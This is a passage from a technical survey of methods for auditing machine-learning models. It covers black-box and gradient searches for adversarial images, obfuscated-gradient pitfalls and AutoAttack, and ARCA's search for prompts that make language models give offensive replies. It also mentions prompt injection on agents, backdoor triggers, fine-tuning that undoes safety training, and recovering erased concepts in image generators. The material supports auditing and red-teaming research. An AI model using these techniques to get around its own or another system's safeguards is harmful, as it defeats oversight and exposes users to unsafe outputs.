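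The kind of random change a search tries can matter more than how many numbers it searches over. Roith and colleagues first searched over the sizes and positions of 50 coloured squares laid over an image, which takes 150 numbers. This search failed on 20.9% of images with Inception v3. When they let the search change the whole image but made every random change a square, the failure rate fell to 1.2%, although the space was about 1,000 times as large. Image networks are especially sensitive to square patches, so nearly every change the search proposed had a reasonable chance of helping.

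The choice between the popular optimisers has to rest on experiments, because theory gives little help. *Gradientless Descent* reports that nobody has proved bounds for CMA-ES beyond convex quadratic functions, and that the bounds for Bayesian optimisation generally grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Many local optima

A gradient gives the direction in which the fitness score rises fastest from the current point, but not whether a higher score exists elsewhere. Fitness scores in audits rarely have a single peak, so a search can end at a local optimum, a point that scores higher than all nearby points but lower than some point further away.

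Zarzecki and Arabas looked for local optima with a simple search that raises randomly chosen pixel values until the label changes, then shrinks each change as far as it can. Different random seeds led to different final images, some better than others, which they take as proof of many local optima. This proof is weak because the search stops raising pixels at the first misclassification, and the pixels it has raised by then are random. The results would therefore differ even if there were only one optimum.

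Their main experiment compares seven optimisers on two classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. The optimisers saw the class probabilities and could change every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to a set limit. Each run had 500 candidates and at most 500 rounds, or up to 250,000 queries. The score rewarded a low probability for the correct class and penalised large changes. These are the success rates with a light penalty (a weight of 0.1):

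| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, limit 0.1 | CIFAR-10, limit 0.2 | ImageNet, limit 0.1 | ImageNet, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61% | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Differential evolution | 60% | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| JADE (self-adjusting differential evolution) | 51% | 82% | 80% | 100% |
| SHADE (a refinement of JADE) | 40% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| SADE (another self-adjusting version) | 38% | 66% | 80% | 100% |
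| Grey wolf optimiser (follows the best few candidates) | 32% | 62% | 90% | 100% |
| INFO (uses weighted averages of candidates) | 26% | 53% | 50% | 85% |

The genetic algorithm came first or tied for first in every column. Zarzecki and Arabas rate it and SHADE highest overall because both succeeded often with small changes to the image. At these limits, ImageNet was easier than CIFAR-10 even though its images contain 49 times as many numbers, probably in part because tiny changes add up over more pixels.

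The ranking is tentative. All the success rates are multiples of 1/77 for CIFAR-10 and 1/20 for ImageNet, which suggests that the experiment used 77 and 20 images respectively. If so, a gap of ten percentage points on ImageNet is a difference of only two images. Without a penalty on the size of its changes, the genetic algorithm succeeded on only 57% of CIFAR-10 images at the larger limit, and every success apparently came in the first round. Removing the penalty should help the search find more failures, so something may have gone wrong in those runs. The study has no random search, CMA-ES or gradient method for comparison.

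Roith and colleagues did include CMA-ES. They tested consensus-based optimisation, which computes a weighted average of all the candidates in each round, giving the best ones the most weight. Each candidate then moves towards this consensus point and makes a random change, which is larger the further away it is. The search is therefore wide at first and narrows as the candidates converge. The table gives the average number of queries in successful runs, with the share of failed runs in brackets. The ImageNet results are for Inception v3 and the coarse grid, and the CMA-ES figures for ImageNet come from an earlier study.

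| Attack | Consensus-based | Natural evolution strategy | Diagonal CMA-ES | Full CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, chosen wrong label | 494 (0%) | 1,823 (0%) | 840 (0%) | not tested |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 417 (1.5%) | 1,388 (1.6%) | 533 (2.8%) | 630 (0.8%) |
| ImageNet, chosen wrong label | 14,478 (3.5%) | 10,164 (1.7%) | 6,768 (6.0%) | 6,662 (0%) |

The query budget was 10,000 per image in the first row and 100,000 in the last. Consensus-based optimisation was fastest on the two easier tasks and slowest on the hardest, where full CMA-ES did best. So an auditor who doesn't know how rare a failure is should not choose an optimiser based on its performance in easy attacks. Averages over successful runs can also mislead. In the one-pixel experiment, a simple method averaged only 32 queries with Inception v3, but it succeeded on 4.3% of images.

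None of these methods is certain to find the global optimum. Consensus-based optimisation has convergence proofs for functions with many local optima, but these make assumptions about the function, and many also assume an infinitely large group of candidates. Roith and colleagues prove that natural evolution strategies, given a smooth function, infinitely many samples and shrinking steps, get arbitrarily close to a point where the gradient is zero. That point may be only a local optimum, a limitation gradient methods share.

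A cloud of candidates averages the slopes across a neighbourhood, which amounts to following the gradient of a blurred score. This has one advantage over following an exact gradient, because blurring smooths away small bumps that could trap a gradient method. But if the cloud is too wide, it also smooths away a narrow peak, which may be the failure the auditor is looking for.

Yes-or-no inputs, such as some columns in a loan application, also increase the number of queries because each combination of their values can have its own optimum. Kerger shows that n such inputs multiply the worst-case number of queries by about 2ⁿ, or about a million for 20 inputs, even if the score is convex in all the other inputs.

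In practice, both kinds of search miss failures. Roith and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist small changes. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack that uses the weights, reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. Consensus-based optimisation, with a million queries spread over five attempts, reduced it to 88.53%, so it found failures that projected gradient descent had missed. Another attack that uses the weights reduced accuracy to 88.0%, so consensus-based optimisation had missed some too.

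## What gradients add and where they fail

In theory, access to the gradient can save an auditor thousands of queries per step, but measured savings are smaller. Weissl and colleagues tested their gradient method, HyNeA, on ImageNet classifiers and found that it needed between 11 and 153 times fewer evaluations than two population-based searches. However, it was barely faster than one of them, and part of its success may come from a better generator.

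### A gradient search through a diffusion model

HyNeA (HyperNet adaptation) generates each test image from scratch. Suppose the auditor wants a picture of a hen that the classifier mislabels. A diffusion model first turns random noise into a picture of a hen, and HyNeA checks that the classifier recognises it. HyNeA then attaches a second network to the diffusion model. This network starts as a copy of parts of the diffusion model, but its output passes through layers whose weights start at zero, so at first it doesn't change the picture. HyNeA feeds the classifier's output into the second network and trains that network, keeping the diffusion model fixed, until the classifier mislabels the picture.

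The training minimises the sum of two terms:

L = ‖X′ − X‖ − log p_t

X is the first picture, X′ is the current one, and p_t is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong answer chosen by the auditor. The first term keeps X′ close to X, pixel by pixel. HyNeA computes the gradient of L with respect to the second network's weights by backpropagating through the classifier and every denoising step. Each training step generates and classifies a new picture, and each new test case starts with an untrained second network.

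The auditor therefore needs the weights of both the generator and the audited model. This access lets the search adjust a whole network. If that network had a million weights, a search using random directions would need about two million queries to match one gradient step, so a gradient-free version of HyNeA would be impractical.

The other two methods use only the audited model's outputs. Mimicry mixes the internal vectors of two StyleGAN images, and GIFTbench varies the noise of a diffusion model by mutation and crossover. Weissl and colleagues ran all three on ImageNet classes such as hen, pizza and teddy bear, with a budget of about 2,700 evaluations per test case. The first three rows below cover the WideResNet-50 classifier, and the human ratings cover ImageNet as a whole.

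| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | REPA-E, a recent diffusion model | StyleGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned |
| Test cases that changed the classifier's answer | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Evaluations per test case | 25 | 2,498 | 700 |
| Time per test case | 94 s | 109 s | 206 s |
| Original label preserved, according to raters | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

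HyNeA made about a hundredth as many evaluations as Mimicry but was only 14 seconds faster. Each HyNeA evaluation took 3.7 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for Mimicry, because it included a full run of the diffusion model and a backward pass through it. HyNeA's times also varied so much between test cases (standard deviation 99 seconds) that the 14-second difference could easily be chance.

The gradient also helped HyNeA target classes more accurately. All of its images ended up in one of the two classes that the classifier had originally ranked highest, while 52% of Mimicry's and 84% of GIFTbench's ended up in other classes. This matters to an auditor looking for one particular confusion. GIFTbench does not target a class, so its figure is not a drawback if the auditor is looking for any error.

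### Whether the picture still shows a hen

All three methods count a success whenever the classifier's answer changes, even if the image has changed class, such as from a hen to a cock, and the new answer is correct. Label preservation, the share of images that people still recognise as the original class, separates real failures from correct answers. Mimicry is especially prone to this problem because it mixes the original image with one from the target class. HyNeA's score includes a pixel term that discourages large changes, but no part of the score measures whether the image still shows the original class, and about a fifth of the human judgements did not confirm the original label.

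The comparison changes when only label-preserving test cases count as real failures. If the rated images are typical, 79% of HyNeA's test cases on WideResNet-50 are real failures, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 24% for Mimicry (29% of the 82% that changed the answer). HyNeA then needs about 32 evaluations and two minutes per real failure. GIFTbench needs around 1,500 evaluations and Mimicry around 10,600, and both take more than seven minutes. HyNeA is therefore four times as fast as Mimicry, although their times were nearly equal before this adjustment.

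On the CelebA faces, the task was to change one attribute in the classifier's output, such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". HyNeA succeeded in every case, GIFTbench in 47% and Mimicry in 1%. Mimicry was the fastest at 52 seconds per test case, against 221 for HyNeA and 1,217 for GIFTbench, but in that time it used nearly its whole budget and almost always failed.

HyNeA's perfect score on faces is hard to interpret because people rated only the ImageNet pictures. Weissl and colleagues describe HyNeA as making an attribute appear or disappear. If it adds glasses to a face and the classifier then detects glasses, the classifier is correct. An auditor would have to look at the faces to learn how many of the changed classifications are errors.

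### How much of the difference comes from gradients

Each method used a different generator on ImageNet, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the gradient from that of the generator. A newer diffusion model makes more realistic pictures whichever algorithm controls it. This confound affects the ratings most, since a poorly generated image of a hen may fail the label test before any search begins.

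The ratings come from only 20 people with valid responses, split into two groups that saw different pictures. Their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each group saw ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, so the 46% for GIFTbench is based on four pictures. Its difference from HyNeA is statistically significant, but mostly because the raters agreed about those four. The gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is based on 20 pictures from each method and is large enough to take seriously.

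Weissl and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they chose its learning rates after trying a range of settings on the same tasks. The evaluation counts for Mimicry may reflect when its runs stopped more than how soon the first failure appeared, because it used over 90% of its budget on average even though it changed the answer in most cases.

A fairer test would run a gradient-free search in HyNeA's own generator with the same score. Weissl and colleagues estimate that Mimicry's budget would take about 1,149 seconds with a diffusion model on ImageNet, which is 0.46 seconds per picture. At that rate, one HyNeA step takes as long as generating eight pictures, and a gradient-free search on WideResNet-50 would have to succeed within about 200 pictures to match HyNeA's time. GIFTbench needed 282 to 700 evaluations in its own generator, depending on the classifier, so the outcome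 is not obvious. The evolution strategy did better in Barbalau and colleagues' comparison on small faces, where both methods used the same classifier.

The gradient probably accounts for much of the large gap in the number of evaluations. The gap was at least elevenfold in every comparison and reached about fortyfold on driving scenes, where HyNeA needed six evaluations and GIFTbench 232. Both used the same diffusion model there to attack an object detector. But Weissl and colleagues report that GIFTbench mostly degraded the pictures until the detector stopped working, so even this comparison is between different kinds of failure.

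### How a model can hide its gradient

HyNeA works because following the gradient changes the classifier's answer. On some models it doesn't, and a gradient search may then find no failures even if there are many. Researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too little to matter to a person but enough to alter a classifier's answer. They measure a classifier's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still gets right after an attack has tried to change each one within a set limit. If the attack is weak, a fragile classifier can still have high robust accuracy.

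Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven seemed strong at least partly because their gradients were hidden. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways this happens and a remedy for each.

A defence may include a step without a useful slope. If it rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change usually has no effect and the slope is zero. The attacker can run the forward pass normally, then treat the rounding step in the backward pass as if it copied its input, which would give it a slope of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

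A defence may also be random. For example, it may resize each image by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw can point the wrong way for the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this but requires more computation.

Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so very long computations can make gradients vanishingly small or extremely large. Over a hundred steps, halving a change each time reduces it by a factor of about 10³⁰, while increasing it by half each time multiplies it by about 10¹⁷. Researchers can avoid this by rewriting the problem so that the search bypasses the long chain. With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

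A classifier can hide its gradient without any special defence, simply by being too confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to the usual attack score, the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. Let z_i be the logit of class i, its raw score before the classifier converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to the image is

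∇(−log p_y) = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where the sum covers the wrong classes. When p_y is close to 1, every p_i is close to 0, and so is every term.

If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a logit of 5 and the other a logit of 0, the wrong class has a probability of 0.7%, which leaves a small but usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 30 doesn't change the classifier's labels, but it reduces the probability of the wrong class to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient disappears, although the classifier is no harder to fool.

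A different score avoids the problem. HyNeA raises the probability of a chosen wrong class t, and the gradient of −log p_t is close to ∇z_y − ∇z_t when the classifier is sure of y. This does not shrink as confidence grows. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 10, 7 and 2, with the first class correct, the DLR is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives the same value, so large logits alone cannot make a classifier look robust.

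### A gradient-free attack as a check on gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simple gradient-free search that is unaffected by hidden gradients, and it became part of the standard test. The search starts by adding thin vertical stripes of random colour to an image. At each step, it shifts the colour of a randomly chosen square as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if this shrinks the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. On a normally trained ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on every image, with an average of 73 queries.

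Croce and Hein combined Square Attack with three attacks that use the weights and called the set AutoAttack. One follows the cross-entropy gradient, another follows the gradient of a DLR score aimed at particular wrong classes, and the third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. AutoAttack counts a classifier as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it with fixed settings on 49 non-random classifiers from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

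The results in the table show what a gradient-free attack can reveal. They give the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, one each from Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

| Classifier | No attack | Cross-entropy gradient | Square Attack | DLR gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 48.0% | 41.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 20.4% | 32.3% |

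The first two classifiers would have appeared very robust if tested with the cross-entropy gradient alone. Square Attack showed otherwise without access to their weights. When the gradient attack used a better score, it outperformed Square Attack on both classifiers and fooled Pang and colleagues' classifier on every image.

Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a limit on the change to each pixel. Square Attack beat the cross-entropy gradient attack on seven of them, but the DLR gradient attack beat Square Attack on six of those seven. On the seventh, Xiao and colleagues' classifier, Square Attack did better than all three attacks that use the weights.

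An auditor with white-box access can always ignore the weights and run a black-box search, so the best white-box test finds at least as many failures as the best black-box test. If a black-box search finds more, the white-box test is faulty. The gradient may be hidden, the score unsuitable, or the attempts too few. On the nine MNIST classifiers, Square Attack did at least as well as every other part of AutoAttack. The number of attempts can matter a lot. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one of these classifiers with the overall size of the change limited to 2.5, projected gradient descent left robust accuracy at 69.2% with one starting point and 36.0% with 100. Square Attack brought it down to 2.4% in a single run.

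Attacks that don't use gradients do not always succeed. In the same test, three other black-box attacks left robust accuracy at 32.4%, 75.8% and 94.9%. SignHunter, which left it at 94.9%, searched only a small part of the permitted changes.

Randomised classifiers reverse the usual result. Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack to them by averaging each score over 20 runs of the classifier, and allowed 1,000 steps, or 20,000 runs per image. One randomised CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.4% accuracy kept a robust accuracy of 78.6% under this attack. An attack using the cross-entropy gradient, also averaged over 20 runs per step, reduced it to 48.8%. Random outputs hinder a search that has to compare individual scores, and an auditor with the weights can average the noise out of the gradient with less computation.

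### What counts as a sound test in 2026

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main benchmark for this kind of robustness. However, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points to newer single attacks that outperform this ensemble, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that results depend heavily on an attack's settings and implementation.

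Researchers also use the comparison between attacks as a diagnostic. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient attack finds none.
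- A larger limit does not lead to more failures.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies the second test to a new defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Square Attack was weaker than all three white-box attacks, as expected if the gradient is sound.

Passing such tests does not prove that the gradient is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they do not cover every case. In Croce and Hein's results, one classifier with 92.8% accuracy kept 59.1% accuracy under the cross-entropy gradient attack and 64.2% under Square Attack. The black-box attack was weaker, so the second warning sign was absent. Yet the full AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 29.4%. The cross-entropy attack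 had missed about half of the failures that AutoAttack found, and Square Attack had missed more.

Recent papers describe hidden gradients in new settings. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers for voting data whose confidence was often so high that they returned exactly 1 and 0. Rounding made their gradients vanish. A modified DLR score solved the problem, replacing the original formula, which needs at least three classes when these classifiers have only two. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that even TRADES, an established method for training robust classifiers, can hide the gradient at some settings. It also describes defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. Some tests overstated the strength of these defences because they computed the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly.

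That last finding matters for audits that use HyNeA or similar methods, which also compute gradients through a diffusion model. If such a search finds no failures, the classifier may be sound, or the gradient may have been lost in the backward pass. The auditor can check the gradient by counting its zero entries and by testing whether small steps improve the score as predicted. The auditor can also run a short gradient-free search with the same generator and score. If it finds failures that the gradient search missed, the auditor should repair the gradient search before reporting its result.

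### Gradients over words

Even with full access to the model, an auditor can do less with gradients on text than on images. A language model represents each token v by an embedding e_v, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the auditor can compute the gradient of a score with respect to these numbers. An image can be changed by a small step along the gradient, but a small step away from the embedding for "cat" usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token. The search has to jump to a different token, and the gradient can only help to choose which.

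It does so through a linear approximation. If the current token is u, the score after replacing it with v is roughly

s(v) ≈ s(u) + (e_v − e_u) · ∇s(e_u)

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Only e_v changes between candidates, so sorting them by e_v · ∇s(e_u) ranks the entire vocabulary after one backward pass. Computing the exact scores for GPT-2, an early language model, would take about 50,000 runs, one for each token.

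The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same from u to v. For example, if embeddings have two numbers, u is at (0, 0) and the gradient there is (1, 2), the formula predicts a gain of 5 for a token at (3, 1) and 2.5 for one at (0.5, 1). But the first token is about three times as far from u, and if the score levels off or falls between u and that token, the second may be the better choice. Sensible methods therefore use the gradient to shortlist tokens and then compute the exact score of each.

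Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, built an auditing method called ARCA on this principle. The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) for a prompt x and a reply o, for example one that is high if the prompt is in French and the reply in English. ARCA then looks for the pair that maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where p(o | x) is the probability that the model gives this reply to this prompt, and λ sets how much that probability counts. The search changes both the prompt and the reply, one token at a time. It stops when the model really does produce the reply and φ is high enough.

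To choose a token v for position i of the reply, ARCA splits the score into two parts. One is the probability of v given everything before it, and a single run of the model gives this exactly for the whole vocabulary. The other part covers φ and the effect of v on the tokens after it. ARCA estimates this part by placing k random tokens v₁ to v_k at position i and averaging the gradients:

estimate(v) = (1/k) Σⱼ e_v · ∇ⱼ[φ(x, o with vⱼ) + λ log p(later tokens | x, earlier tokens, vⱼ)]

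Here ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of vⱼ. ARCA adds the two parts, ranks all the tokens by the sum, computes the exact score for the top few and keeps the token that scores best.

The split matters because no tokens follow the last token of the reply, so its embedding has no effect on log p(o | x) and the gradient of that term is again zero. AutoPrompt, an older method, ranks tokens by the gradient alone, which ignores how likely the model is to produce the token. In a test that required an innocuous prompt with an offensive reply, ARCA reliably found examples, while AutoPrompt found none.

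Averaging the gradient over random tokens made a large difference by itself. Jones and colleagues also fixed the reply in advance and searched only for a prompt that produces it. In that setting, ARCA and AutoPrompt differ only in where they compute the gradient. ARCA averages it over random tokens, and AutoPrompt uses the current token. For three-token replies from GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs and AutoPrompt in 29%, counting only replies that at least one run of any method had reached. The gradient at one token is evidently a poor guide to distant replacements. A third method, GBDA, treats each position as an adjustable mixture of tokens so that it can follow the gradient in small steps, and it succeeded in 4% of runs.

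The search also exploited faults in its score. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to judge whether a reply was offensive, ARCA returned text that the network wrongly rated as offensive. They replaced the network with a simpler score that adds up a value for each token.

ARCA needs the model's weights, and Jones and colleagues leave auditing through an ordinary API as an open problem. They did take 100 ARCA prompts that made GPT-2 produce an offensive reply and try them on GPT-3, a larger model they could only query, where 20 also produced one. An auditor can therefore run a gradient search on an open model and test the resulting prompts on a closed one, but this will miss failures specific to the closed model.

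All the methods in Jones and colleagues' comparison use gradients, so the study does not show how much the gradient improves on trying replacements without it. More recently, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that a black-box search clearly outperformed a gradient-based one on language-model agents. They attributed this to the gradient method's instability at reasonable computing budgets. As with images, this result exposes a weakness in the gradient search, but the weights may still be useful. An auditor who has the weights can test whether the gradient helps by replacing its shortlist with randomly chosen tokens and giving both versions the same amount of computation.

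## What access to weights and activations adds

The gradient methods described so far all produce an input, such as a picture or a prompt, that a gradient-free search could in principle also find. An auditor who has the weights can also change a model's activations while it runs, read what they encode, or train the model on new examples. Searching over inputs cannot replace these methods. Their value is clearest in audits of image generators altered to forget a concept. The evidence on language models is more mixed, and the best tools in one large comparison were black-box.

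### Working on the model instead of its inputs

A neural network turns an input x into activations h at some layer and computes the output from h. A search over inputs only reaches the values of h that some x produces, whereas an auditor who can write to the layer can set h to anything. This helps when the input that causes a failure is hard to guess. Suppose a language model has a backdoor that makes it misbehave after one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and a wrong guess usually reveals nothing about the right one. The trigger may push the activations in a certain direction, which the auditor can look for with gradient steps because activations, unlike tokens, vary continuously. Casper and colleagues add that such searches need less backpropagation, since the gradient doesn't have to be computed back to the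 input.

If no change to the activations h up to a certain size causes a failure, then no input that changes h by that much or less causes one either. A model that withstands a thorough search over activations has therefore passed a harder test than one that withstands a search over inputs. However, searching over activations can produce false alarms, because there may be no input that produces the activations the auditor found. The auditor still has to look for a real input that has the same effect.

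Auditors often read a concept from the activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor might worry that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and check them for pandering, but access to the activations also lets the auditor train a probe to tell the two groups of users apart. If the activations at one layer, across the whole conversation, contained no information about the user's politics, nothing computed from them could depend on those politics. This would be true of every conversation of this kind, including those the auditor never tried.

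A probe that does no better than chance may just be too simple or have had too few training examples. Even a successful probe doesn't prove sycophancy, since a model can represent a user's politics without this affecting its answers. The auditor can check by removing the direction the probe relies on and seeing whether the answers change, which again requires write access to the activations.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Training a language model to refuse harmful requests can leave the underlying ability in place. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An auditor who does the same under controlled conditions learns what the model could do if its weights leaked, or if the developer let customers fine-tune it.

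A skill that appears after fine-tuning may have been dormant, or the model may have just learned it. To tell which, the auditor can give the same training to a similar model that never had the skill and compare how quickly the two improve. The distinction matters for checking whether a developer really removed a skill, but much less for the risk of misuse, because a model that becomes dangerous after a hundred examples is a problem either way.

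### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access for reasons besides the strength of the attacks. The results of a black-box audit depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the answers without fixing the model. The auditor also can't tell which part of a system is responsible for a result. If a chat service refuses a harmful request, either the model or a separate filter may have stopped it, so the auditor doesn't know what would happen if someone got around the filter. The model's explanations of its decisions are unreliable too, because they often don't match how it reached them. When a black-box audit finds a failure, the main remedy is to train the model on the failing examples, which may leave the cause untouched.

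They also regard many black-box attacks as indirect versions of white-box ones. Some use thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that could be computed directly from the weights. Others build an attack on an open model and then try it on the closed one.

Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive, particularly on language models. Their examples include local search, evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, and generating many candidates and keeping the best. People wrote some of the most effective attacks on language models by hand. Casper and colleagues still want auditors to use white-box methods as well, because the two kinds of method tend to find different failures. Many black-box methods produce readable prompts, while the strongest white-box methods often produce gibberish that a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to try.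 An auditor can also combine the two by starting one search from the result of another.

Cen and Alur, writing in the same year, argue that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. The training data, training procedure and architecture don't determine how the finished model behaves, whereas queries produce evidence about the model people will use. Queries also let the auditor try hypothetical cases before release, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur argue that an AI system is guaranteed to behave in a black-box audit as it would in practice, unlike human recruiters, who could hide their preferences during an audit.

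That guarantee is too strong, because it holds only if the auditor queries the same version that customers use, with the same filters and instructions, and if the developer hasn't tuned the answers to the test. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always enough, and propose that the claim under test should decide what further access the auditor gets. An auditor needs only queries to test whether a lender's model approves men and women at similar rates on a set of applications. Queries are not enough to test a developer's claim that an image generator has lost the ability to draw something, because that claim concerns what the model contains as well as what it produces.

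### Image generators that were meant to forget

Developers use concept erasure to stop a text-to-image model from drawing something, such as nudity, a trademark or a living artist's style, without retraining it from scratch. The usual test is to prompt the model for the concept and count how often it appears. A model can pass because it has lost the ability to draw the concept, or because it retains the ability but the prompt no longer triggers it.

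*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to suspect the second explanation. Erasure methods mostly edit the text encoder or the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. The cross-attention weights they typically change make up only 2.23% of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Deng and colleagues used an existing audit that bypasses the prompt. It gives the network a partly denoised image containing information about the erased concept and measures whether the network completes it. Models that resisted adversarial prompts after erasure still completed the image, and the problem grew with the number of concepts erased.

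Deng and colleagues were also presenting their own erasure method, which they report scores 3.84 times better on this kind of audit than its strongest rival. The audit has a weakness, because the partly denoised image already contains some information about the erased concept. A network never trained on images of golf balls might still turn a blurry white sphere with dimples into an image that a detector classifies as a golf ball. Running the audit on such a network would show how much of the score comes from the partly denoised image.

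### Restoring a concept through its activations

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares each erased model with its original using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The audit identifies the features that responded to the concept in the original but respond less after erasure. It then adds the original's response back into the erased model during image generation, leaving the prompts and weights unchanged, and checks whether the concept returns. The auditor therefore needs to read the activations of both models and write to those of the erased one.

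The main experiment tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, giving 78 method-concept pairs. In 21% of the 15,600 combinations of prompt and random seed, ordinary prompting was enough to make the erased model draw a concept that the original drew clearly. For 11 pairs, too few suitable images remained to test recovery. For the other 67, Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the selected features beat random features of the same strength both in a statistical test and by at least 20 percentage points.

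The concept came back in 22 pairs under one rule for choosing which layers to alter, in 37 under the other, and in 40 under at least one of the two. These 40 include 26 of the 28 pairs involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

The result is less solid than these counts suggest. Automatic detectors decided whether the concept had returned, and some accepted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. The detector recognised the painter Seurat's style in 94% of the restored images from one erased model, but in only 19% when Shi and colleagues gave it the alternative label "a pointillist painting". They call the main experiment exploratory because earlier results on the test scenes had influenced some of their choices. In a fresh test with settings fixed in advance, the cat returned in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with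 76% for the same pair in the main experiment. Random features produced no cats in the fresh test, so there was still an effect, but it fell short of the 20-point margin.

The source of the restored cat is also uncertain. When Shi and colleagues applied an early version of their cat features to 40 prompts for dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of the images, compared with three when the features were random. The added activations evidently carry a good deal of information about cats themselves, so the erased model may be relying on that information rather than on knowledge it had retained.

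### More access did not always find more

Shi and colleagues also ran other methods on the same 67 pairs. The table uses the layer rule that recovered 22 pairs. Success is the average share of test images in which a detector found the concept.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Success | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder audit | Activations of both models | 21% | 22 |
| Features chosen by a different formula | Activations of both models | 19% | 17 |
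| Random features of equal strength | Activations of the erased model | 2% | – |
| Altered sampler noise, one try | Control of the sampler | 4% | 1 |
| Altered sampler noise, best of 24 | Control of the sampler | 39% | 38 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Gradients, and a target picture from the original model | 42% | 42 |
| Concept Inversion | Gradients, and 25 reference pictures | 66% | 56 |

The sparse features matter, since random ones did almost nothing. But the two gradient methods, which search for text inputs, found more than the activation audit. The noise method also found more, although it needs neither gradients nor activations and only keeps the best of 24 attempts. The comparison unfairly favors the noise method, because 24 attempts give a detector 24 chances to make a mistake, while the activation audit gets one image per prompt. With the better layer rule, the activation audit averaged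 40%, about level with the noise method. An auditor who controls only a generator's sampler can therefore still test an erasure claim fairly rigorously.

Each method also missed concepts that another found. Neither the sparse-autoencoder audit nor the methods with more access ever brought back Monet's style. A cruder intervention, which adds the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the concept, brought it back in 88% of images for one erased model.

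Fine-tuning was the strongest test in a small trial. For five of the pairs, Shi and colleagues briefly trained the erased model with the original as its guide. The concept returned in 61% to 100% of images, including every image for the Van Gogh pair, where the activation audit had found nothing. Because the original model may have reintroduced the concept during training, this result supports a warning that erasure is easy to reverse, but not a claim that the concept was never removed.

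### Measuring how hard a concept is to bring back

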